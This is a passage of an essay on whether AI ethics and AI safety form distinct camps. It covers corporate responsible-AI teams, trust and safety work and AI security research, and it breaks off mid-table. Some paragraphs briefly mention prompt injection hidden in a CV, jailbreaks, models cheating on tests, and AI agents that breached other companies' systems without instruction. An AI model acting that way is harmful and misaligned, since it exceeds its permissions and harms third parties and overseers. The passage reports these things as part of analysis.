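This network is small and its makers chose the papers, as other safety researchers soon pointed out. One noted that a single training programme had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection. Papers on reading lists also tend to have many authors, which makes a network look well connected. The split between universities and companies is probably real, since people who join a company with publication rules will find it harder to write with outsiders. But the size of the split could change a lot with a wider collection.

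### Two camps by assumption

Bristow and colleagues argue that a simple binary is a poor model of the debate about AI. The two large studies can't settle whether they are right, because both began by dividing the field into two camps. Roytburg and Miller wrote two keyword lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made two collections and said they assumed the distinction because it was useful. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a recent movement to bring social science into safety research, where one would expect to find many of the people between the camps.

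A study built this way can measure how far apart the two groups are, but almost any two labels would produce some distance. Dividing the same 4,564 authors into those who work in Asia and those who work elsewhere would probably show homophily far above chance, but nobody would conclude that AI research consists of those two camps. A comparison of two groups would find a gap even if the field contained five groups, or thirty.

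To find out how many groups there are, researchers would have to look for divisions in the network without using the camp labels. The usual method is to have a program search for the division with the highest modularity, which is the share of ties that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Roytburg and Miller's two camps score 0.83 minus 0.51, or about 0.33 before rounding. The maximum score is 0.5 for two equal groups and 0.9 for ten. A program can find divisions that score above zero even in random networks, so researchers would also have to run it on rewired copies of the network for comparison.

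If the best division had two parts that matched the ethics and safety labels, that would be strong evidence for the usual picture, much stronger than the 83.1% figure. If it had forty parts, each a university department or a company, the camps would be at most a loose pattern among groups formed mainly by workplace. A result in between, with perhaps six groups, would be the most interesting. Some groups might be purely ethics or purely safety, and others might be people who work on attacks or privacy and have no particular reason to join either camp.

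Researchers could do the same with the text of the papers. Roytburg and Miller mapped their collection by similarity of meaning, but they set the program to make ten clusters and didn't compare these with the two camps. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* describes a project that maps topics, co-authorship and citations within AI ethics. The project might show whether reformists and abolitionists write with each other, but it doesn't cover AI safety.

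Even when a program chooses the number of groups itself, someone has to decide which papers it analyzes. A collection that starts from ethics and safety keywords will contain few people who work on AI harms under another name, and hardly anyone whose job is to decide what an AI product may do and who never publishes a paper about it.

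## Interview studies of corporate responsible-AI teams

Most of the people who decide what an AI product may do work for the company that makes it, in teams with names like "responsible AI". Researchers have had to find and interview them to learn about their work. The teams are a good test of whether AI ethics and AI safety are separate camps, because one employer may expect the same team to worry about both biased hiring and chemical weapons.

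### What the teams do

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that ranks job applications. The responsible-AI team may ask the engineers early on to fill in an impact assessment. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes a few companies where a product that counts as a "sensitive use" then needs a committee's approval. Testers check whether the program ranks equally qualified men and women differently. Red-teamers attack it, perhaps by hiding an instruction in a CV to see whether the program follows it. Someone records what data the model was trained on and where it performs badly, and someone else checks whether the product complies with privacy and discrimination law.

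Most of this depends on engineers in other teams, who have their own deadlines. One interviewee, a doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call Ayesha, said of them, "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

### More routine, still short of staff

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of this work. It reviews 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 people each.

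Responsible-AI work has become more systematic. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and some who found bias did so "by happenstance". In studies from 2023 onwards, more practitioners described set procedures, and companies had created jobs such as AI ethics specialist. For some staff, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Teams are short of people and time, especially at start-ups. About as many studies find that the staff lack training. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from the other columns. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and cited the ones they liked as proof that the model was fair.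 That proves little, because the measures conflict, as the COMPAS dispute showed, and a model will probably pass at least one if enough are tried.

The improvement is harder to establish than the complaints, because most of the evidence compares different people at different times. A study by Vaast avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, including Solon Barocas, who co-founded the 2014 fairness workshop, and all nine have published studies of this kind. That could make them too lenient toward the industry, though their main finding is critical of employers like Microsoft. The count of 120 studies also does not measure what share of companies have these problems. Researchers who ask about obstacles will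 hear about them, and only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is one of very few studies whose researchers watched the work being done. They spent part of 2023 inside one technology organisation, where they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance employee and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the organisation's checklists and templates, but found that the bigger problem was project staff's resistance to using them at all. If they had interviewed only the governance team, they might well have come away with a request for better templates.

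Companies seldom allow that kind of access. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on 22 interviews partly because red-teaming in industry is usually confidential, and several interviewees were students, who can say little about working in a company. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) used a survey and interviews to ask whether commercial teams involve the people their systems affect, and found that practice falls short of official guidance. The survey service had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers looked for people with skills such as coding and then asked about their experience with AI.

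### Responsibility without authority

Three older studies explain why the staff get stuck. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, nearly all responsible for ethics at large companies with offices in California, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They call these people "ethics owners" because in corporate language a project's owner is the person responsible for it. They argue that the owners work within the three beliefs that caused the problems they are supposed to address: that the most talented people are the best judges, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market limits what a company can do. A checklist fits all three beliefs and can leave the impression that ethics "has been done". One engineer told them that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

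In late 2019, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. Of the 26, 21 were in the United States. More than half worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it on top of their official job. Most said their companies acted only under outside pressure, above all from the press. Three years after ProPublica's COMPAS story, some staff still got attention in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model that was about to go into use.

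Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and found three main obstacles. Product launches took precedence, and managers resisted anything that might delay one. Companies rewarded measurable results, but nobody could say what score would make a model fair. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships that staff relied on because they had no power to insist.

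Ethics staff adapted by presenting their work in other terms. An interviewee called Kate said she "very rarely" used words like "fairness" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Sorting people into camps by their vocabulary would miss her. Staff also cite customers who want explanations, or the law, which Deng and colleagues found to be a powerful argument. Arguments from profit are riskier, because a company that accepts them may stop listening when fairness costs money.

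### Who agrees to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised them not to take part, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. Because of these refusals, the studies may overstate employees' frustration if contented employees were less likely to talk, or understate it if people with the worst stories had signed the strictest agreements. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees through other interviewees, which builds trust but tends to produce a sample of people who know and agree with one another.

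Interviews with willing participants can show how something happens. For example, an intern's story about three bosses explains how a reorganisation makes a team forget what it has already tried. But readers can't tell from it how many companies reorganise that often, or whether the ethics team was right about the product.

Interviews with a responsible-AI team cannot show whether colleagues elsewhere in the company have heard of it, so it helps to talk to people outside the team too. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director, whom they call Siva, who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, even though academics had publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias several times. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company,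 though six acquaintances are a tiny sample.

### Dismissals and closures

Public events are a useful check on interview studies because they don't depend on who agrees to an interview. In the best-known case, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

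| Date | Company | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Machine-learning ethics | The company laid off most of the team |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and society | The company laid off the remaining members, but kept its Office of Responsible AI |
| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI | The company split the team up and moved most members to generative AI |
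| April 2024 | Google | Responsible AI | The teams in Google's research division moved to DeepMind |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment | The team closed after both its leaders resigned |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness | The company split the work among existing teams, but denies disbanding the team |
| September 2026 | Google | AI responsibility | The team was due to move from DeepMind to global affairs |

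The cases support what the interviewees said about reorganisations and insecure jobs. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team, had co-authored Rakova's study and went through what it described. Some of that study's interviewees had also left their organisations within a year of their interviews. The interviews are not fully independent of the cases, though, because many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed named Gebru when they talked about risk, so some of their fear came from news of her case. But Rakova and colleagues did their interviews before Gebru left Google, and they already found volunteers who were risking their careers.

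The closures are harder to reconcile with the growing professionalism that Deng and colleagues describe, because three of the closures happened in the same years. Both can be true if companies close central teams and give the work to legal staff and product teams, so that more people do some of it but nobody is in a position to judge the product as a whole.

### Ethics teams and alignment teams

OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted less than a year, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to products. Ethics staff had told Ali and colleagues almost exactly the same thing about launches.

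Companies changed both kinds of team and explained the changes in similar ways. Google said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". OpenAI reportedly split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, while OpenAI said the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that responsibility now lies with senior staff in separate teams, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

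Ethics staff more often lost their jobs through dismissals and layoffs, whereas the leaders of superalignment resigned. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work, and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever started a company. Gebru had to raise foundation money to start DAIR. A likely reason for the difference is that techniques for making a model do as its makers intend also make it a better product, so rival companies compete for the people who develop them, while an audit that finds bias is more likely to delay a launch.

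Some of the layoffs are weak evidence that companies singled out ethics. Twitter, for example, dismissed about half its staff in the same week. Microsoft is a stronger case because it cut all of that team while cutting fewer than 5% of its employees overall.

Since then, staff who work on catastrophic risks have had much the same trouble. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. Ethics staff had described a similar conflict years earlier, when they needed permission to delay a launch from the managers responsible for it.

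### Common ground or cover

Google's AI responsibility team is the best evidence that responsible-AI staff bring the two camps together. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Research on these two subjects might go to different conferences, but at Google one team does both under the same manager and budget.

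That doesn't mean the people work together. Someone who tests whether a model will explain how to make nerve gas needs different training from someone who studies lonely users, and the two may rarely meet. The three older interview studies were about budgets, managers and obstacles, so they don't show which camp people felt close to. Ten of Rakova's interviewees had studied social science, eight computer science and seven law or policy, whereas Ahmed and colleagues found engineers, mathematicians and physicists in AI safety. Companies seem to have drawn much of this staff from the ethics side and given some of them safety work later.

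The same Google team is also the best recent evidence for the less favorable view, that these employees belong to the company first and help shield it from criticism. The team's findings might embarrass Google, yet it was joining the unit that handles lobbying and public policy, where people's job is to defend the company. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes worries inside the company that the move could make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

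Metcalf and colleagues give reasons to take seriously the idea that these teams serve as cover for their companies, but they don't doubt the motives of the people they met. Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a label, because some staff do get products changed, through persuasion and at some risk to themselves. The two groups of researchers are partly answering different questions. A sincere employee can still be useful as cover, since the company can point to the team whether or not it follows the team's advice.

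To find out which happens more often, one would need to know how many launches the teams delayed, changed or stopped. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to release, so outsiders mostly see the team's failures. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't carry out. Clients may still have accepted most of the advice, because one ignored recommendation is enough to put an auditor in the 80%.

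There is much clearer evidence of the company's power over these staff than of their loyalty to it. Dave, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected that if something went wrong near a launch, he would be the one who saw it and had to blow the whistle, without protection. Alignment researchers who have publicly resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic faced a similar choice, so they have more in common with Dave than the names of the two camps suggest.

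## Case evidence on trust and safety professionals

Responsible-AI staff mostly review products before launch, while trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on what people may do with them afterwards. At an AI company, trust and safety staff deal with teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates and fraudsters who use chatbots to write love letters. Companies were hiring for this work years before anyone spoke of two camps in AI.

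### From spam to chatbots

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a trust and safety team, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* by the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the profession's main body. People who ran websites deleted abusive comments and blocked troublemakers themselves, and the first systematic efforts targeted spam. As email, online shops and then social media gained users, they also attracted fraudsters, extremists and people who trade images of child sexual abuse, and companies hired specialists in each kind of abuse.

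TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* names eBay as an early user of the phrase "trust and safety." "Trust" meant trust among eBay's users and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping those users safe. Protecting customers was hard to distinguish from protecting the business from the beginning. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026), a study of eBay from 1995 to 2007, traces the company's control over users to corporate pressures as it went from start-up to public company.

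The professional bodies came much later. In 2017 the law professor Eric Goldman read a draft of FOSTA, an American law against online sex trafficking, and was stunned by how little its drafters knew about content moderation. His *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* describes the conferences that followed and led to the association's launch in 2020. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* began in 2021, and the association held its first annual conference, TrustCon, in 2022.

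*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites TSPA's estimate that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide. That is over twenty times the number of authors in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, although the TSPA figure counts jobs rather than authors. TSPA has a little over 2,000 members, a small minority of the profession.

The evidence that trust and safety staff moved into AI companies consists mostly of individual careers, and it does not show how many people moved. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, and Alice Goguen Hunsberger has worked in the field at both OpenAI and the dating app Grindr. OpenAI has also advertised in Dublin for an analyst to handle content moderation, user reports, appeals and escalations, the same tasks that staff do at social media companies.

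### The working method

An image generator's trust and safety team needs a written policy that forbids users from requesting a nude version of a colleague's photo but still allows an artist to draw a nude. Such a policy is hard to word because reviewers have to apply it to cases nobody foresaw. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. One described how rules against slurs can also apply to people who are reclaiming a slur, or who post a screenshot of the abuse they received.

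Companies detect violations through user complaints, programs that estimate whether an image or message breaks the rules, and matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints from known abuse images. Matching works very well on old pictures that people keep sharing but badly on a picture that an AI system has just made.

**Enforcement** can mean refusing the request, warning the user or closing the account. Social media companies can also label a post or show it to fewer people. A user who thinks the decision was wrong, such as a nurse who uploaded a photo of a patient's rash, can **appeal**. **Reporting** includes alerting the police or a child-protection body, and publishing figures on removals and closed accounts. The team then revises its policy because people find ways round it, and one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that "the project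 can never be finished".

A fairness auditor would run an image generator on thousands of photographs and compare its errors between groups. An alignment researcher might give a model a chance to cheat on a test and see whether it does. Both are looking for a fault in the system, while trust and safety staff more often look for people who are misusing it. Under one definition of their field, such people are "often using products the way they are designed to work". An app that undresses women in photographs, for example, can harm them even if it has no bias and no hidden goal.

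### Sexual deepfakes and child-abuse images

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION-5B was a huge public list of captioned web images that developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel relied on fingerprint matching, a technique of the trust and safety profession, and Stanford publishes the profession's journal. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline.

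AI ethics researchers had come close to this finding two years earlier. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and two colleagues reported that a smaller predecessor of the list contained pornography and images of rape. They asked what goes into training data and who is harmed by it, which are standard questions in AI ethics. Thiel asked a child-protection question, and answering it required databases that few academics can use.

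Cleaning the training data solves only part of the problem. A generator that has learned from lawful pictures of naked adults and of clothed children may be able to combine the two. "Nudification" apps start from an ordinary photograph of a real person, so the victim doesn't need to appear in the training data.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the wording in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

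On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. Trust and safety staff at those companies will therefore probably do much of the practical enforcement. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". This is a fair criticism of the trust and safety profession, which for most of its history has focused on removing content.

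NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible one day after the ban began. That is too soon to tell much about whether the ban will work.

The EU ban on AI nudifier apps resembles the abolitionist position in AI ethics, since it ends a practice instead of improving the tool. But its main promoter was a politician. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the amendment. Trust and safety professionals had also been working on the problem. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes panels on nudification at TrustCon in 2025.

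### Company reports on misuse

AI companies also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their products, as OpenAI has done since early 2024. In its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI's investigators describe two covert influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts they had closed.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that set up a fake research centre claiming to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators hired local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

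The other campaign was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

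OpenAI's investigators concluded that both campaigns closely resembled campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. This finding is believable, but also convenient for the company that sells the tool. The same is true of the investigators' judgment in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that a fake think tank had reached fairly small audiences. Nobody outside the company can see the accounts, and newspapers mostly repeat what OpenAI has published. However, a company interested only in its image would have had little reason to mention the official denials.

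Publishing can also help companies track malicious users who switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report from Anthropic let OpenAI's investigators connect a campaign on Anthropic's model to one they had shut down the year before. The same people had moved from one company's model to the other's, which neither company would have known from its own records.

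The reports don't give error rates, so readers can't tell how many campaigns the investigators missed or how many innocent people lost their accounts by mistake. Appeals won't reveal much about the difficult cases either, because someone running a covert campaign is unlikely to appeal.

### Did either camp have these harms at its centre?

Both camps have listed harms that trust and safety professionals work on, but neither camp's best-known work is about them. The 2021 paper on the risks of language models that Birhane and Geoffrey Irving co-wrote includes disinformation and fraud, and Bengio and colleagues cover criminal uses of AI-generated content in their 2026 report. AI ethics was closer to the problem of sexual deepfakes because of its concern with consent and harm to women, while AI safety was somewhat closer to that of influence campaigns because it studies deliberate misuse.

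In these two cases, a child-safety researcher, a legislator and investigators at a company did most of the work. This is evidence against the idea that the two camps cover everyone who matters. A couple of clear cases can be enough to refute a claim about everyone, but they can't show how large the gap is. Trust and safety staff specialise in both kinds of case, so the profession was bound to look important. It would hardly have appeared if the cases had been a bank's refusal of loans and a model that cheats on its tests.

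*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) offers broader evidence from 43 experts in child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, online scams and violent extremism. They said generative AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but could also help defenders by finding harmful material at scale and sparing moderators from viewing it. The study calls for closer work with AI communities, which suggests that trust and safety does not already belong to one of them.

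### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, American politicians have attacked trust and safety as censorship. Platformer describes Elon Musk dismantling moderation at X, Meta scaling back its moderation to a lesser extent, and the Republican congressman Jim Jordan berating companies at hearings for having discussed content removals with the previous administration.

In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to review the careers of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. WBHM's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing ‘censorship’*, an NPR report, lists fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety among the kinds of work officers were to look for. Officers were to refuse anyone responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. Hunsberger replied that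 trust and safety work includes stopping child abuse images, fraud and sexual extortion. Later that month the department barred five people it accused of pressing American platforms to censor, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*.

A coalition of researchers sued over the policy of visa denials and deportations, and in July 2026 Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked it (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). Boasberg wrote that foreigners could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation". The Knight First Amendment Institute still lists the case, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, as ongoing.

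Companies have dismissed many trust and safety staff. Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, argue that the field is turning into legal compliance, with paperwork replacing collaboration on safer products. A reply in Tech Policy Press argues that they underplay politics and that recent harms come from companies' lack of concern, not from too much compliance. The two explanations may apply in different places, since European law encourages companies to keep compliance staff, while American politics discourages them from talking about their other trust and safety staff.

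### A constituency or a job

The profession could be counted as a third constituency because it has nearly everything the two camps have: its own name, association, conference, journal and method. Its members also have different backgrounds from people in the two camps. Of the 27 people who told Shulruff and Menking what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, and only five computer science. By far the most common reason they gave for doing the work was to protect users.

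Shulruff and Menking concede that trust and safety is arguably not yet a profession, because it requires no particular training or licence. They also cite a 2023 study by Denyer Willis, who interviewed 64 professionals, observed a group drawn from several companies, and concluded that they mainly protect their employers. Shulruff and Menking found many of their own interviewees at industry events and through one another, and most had been managers or directors, so they probably heard from the more committed people. The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, since a company that lets fraudsters in loses customers. Better evidence of whom staff protect would be how they act when the interests of the company and its users diverge.

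Trust and safety professionals have mostly stayed silent. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, some said they had no leverage over their companies, and others said their work succeeds largely because they keep it out of the press. The Trust & Safety Professional Association calls itself non-partisan in *What We Do*. Nobody seems to have surveyed its members on whether AI might cause human extinction, and a fraud investigator could do the job well whatever their opinion on the subject.

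Trust and safety professionals are a third constituency in that they have their own organisations and daily work, but they don't share a set of opinions. The State Department's memo has complicated this by treating the job as a political position, whether or not the people doing it held one. They would still make better parliamentary witnesses on nudification apps than most members of either camp, if their employers let them testify.

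## Case evidence on AI security researchers and national-security analysts

Like trust and safety staff, who deal with people who misuse a product, AI security researchers and national-security analysts spend their time on people with bad intentions. The two groups have little else in common besides the word "security". AI security researchers study deliberate attacks on or using AI systems, and how to defend against them. National-security analysts study how AI affects the power and safety of states. A security researcher might spend a month getting a chatbot to reveal its training data, while an analyst spends it estimating how many advanced chips China can buy.

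### Starting from an attacker

The first research on attacking machine learning was about spam. Email programs learned to recognise spam from examples, so spammers changed their wording, and in 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described the contest as a game between a classifier and an opponent. Machine learning normally assumes that new data will resemble the training data, and that assumption fails when somebody chooses the new data to fool the program. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed that an attacker could also slip bad examples into the training data.

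The field stayed small until December 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that the best image-recognition networks mislabeled pictures after changes too slight for a person to notice. One of those colleagues, Ilya Sutskever, co-led OpenAI's superalignment team ten years later. Researchers have since shown that outsiders can copy a model by querying it, find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data, and hide instructions in text that a chatbot will read.

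Many of these papers appeared at computer security conferences, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, where most other papers are not about AI. A specialist workshop on AI and security held its 16th meeting in 2023, so security researchers had their own places to meet before FAccT or AIES existed. The SaTML conference started in 2023.

AI security researchers also start their papers differently, by describing the attacker in what they call a threat model. For a bank's fraud detector, the attacker might be a rival firm that wants a copy of it and can send it transactions and see the verdicts, but can't get into the bank's computers. A defence that works against the rival firm may fail against a bribed employee, so a claim that a system is "secure" means little without a description of the attacker.

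Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that assuming an attacker changes how risk is calculated. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. Ten million ordinary prompts will produce about ten dangerous answers, and a safety team might reasonably work on a more common fault first. But an attacker who finds the right prompt can use it every time, so for a security team the failure rate is 100%. Past statistics are also a poor guide because attackers keep changing their methods.

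This explains a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics say the bomb-making advice people get from jailbroken chatbots is too naive and impractical to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that a security researcher would care that the guardrail broke, whatever the chatbot said, because the same kind of guardrail will have to hold on much more capable models. The critics were probably right about the harm at the time, but the reply has held up better because models have become much more capable.

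### Accident or attack

The usual way to separate safety from security is by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, so she adds a checksum, a number computed from the message that Bob can recompute and compare. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

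A self-driving car has a safety problem if a sudden downpour confuses its cameras and a security problem if a hacker disables its brakes. According to Lin and colleagues, a security problem always involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use.

Bias counts as a safety flaw under this definition. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased. By their rule, the *Gender Shades* audit and research on reward hacking are both safety work, because nobody intends face-analysis programs to fail on darker-skinned women or machines to cheat on their scores. Sorting by intent therefore groups the ethics and safety camps together and separates them from the security researchers.

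But intent is hard to use as a dividing line. Qi and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by what needs protecting. On their account, safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two rules give different answers when applied to the same cases.

| Case | Sorted by intent | Sorted by what needs protecting |
|---|---|---|
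| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety |
| A rival firm copies a model | Security | Security |
| A fraudster asks a chatbot for a scam letter and gets it | Security | Safety |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers, though nobody told it to | Safety | Safety |

The fraudster is the difficult case because Lin and colleagues list intentional misuse under security, but their formal definition covers only attacks on the system. A fraudster who gets the system to write a scam letter just by asking hasn't attacked it. This is platform abuse, which trust and safety staff handle daily.

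The AI agent is difficult for another reason. Both rules put it under safety, but the company it broke into would certainly call the police or its security team. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

Many people who provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages in 2016 were amusing themselves, and Qi and colleagues place them in a grey area between ordinary users and attackers. Safety and security failures can also lead to one another. A hijacked car may crash, and someone running a disinformation campaign may exploit a model's known biases.

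Safety and security can also conflict. Publishing how a model works helps both auditors and attackers find its faults. Lin and colleagues point out that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. A company's security and fairness teams may therefore want different versions of the product.

### Analysts who start from a rival state

The analysts write for ministers, generals and congressional staff, and seldom attack or build AI systems themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, is the best-known centre devoted to the subject. It studies topics such as chip supply chains, the movement of skilled researchers and what the Chinese military buys. RAND, an American non-profit that grew out of a post-war Air Force project, studies most areas of public policy. Its work on AI includes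 a 2024 report on how to stop spies and thieves from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND researchers also had teams plan a fictional biological attack with and without the chatbots of 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

Model theft is a familiar problem to AI security researchers, but national-security analysts are more likely to ask which country the thief works for and which agency should respond. Analysts at several think tanks raised similar questions after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security in June 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned whether the right offices would be in charge, since the Treasury would lead a new clearing house for software flaws while the departments with most of the expertise only advised it. In the Council on Foreign Relations'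 *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen thought the hardest part would be deciding which models the order covers.

Some analysts have also taken up the safety camp's central fear. In 2026 the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, published *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?*, whose title could have come from MIRI. After the summer's break-ins, LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, joined a panel with a CSIS centre on why companies had failed to contain their AI agents. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's managing director for US law, called for mandatory reporting of such incidents. Lawyers, foreign-policy specialists and alignment researchers now want much the same information from the companies, though not always for the same reasons.

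Funding is the hardest evidence to reconcile with treating the analysts as a separate group. The US government pays for most of RAND's work, but CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of AI safety. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research arm and published a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later became head of RAND, and *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

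Sorting people by funder would therefore put much of CSET in the safety camp. Sorting by subject would leave out most of its work, because a study of chip exports need not cover alignment. A shared funder shows that somebody in AI safety thought national-security analysis would help, but the analysts themselves may not worry about extinction, and many of RAND's military clients want AI for their own reasons.

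### Two institutes change their names

In 2023 the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. By June 2025 both governments had removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Official documents describe what each government wanted its institute to do after the renaming.

| | UK: AI Safety Institute became AI Security Institute, February 2025 | US: AI Safety Institute became Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 |
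|---|---|---|
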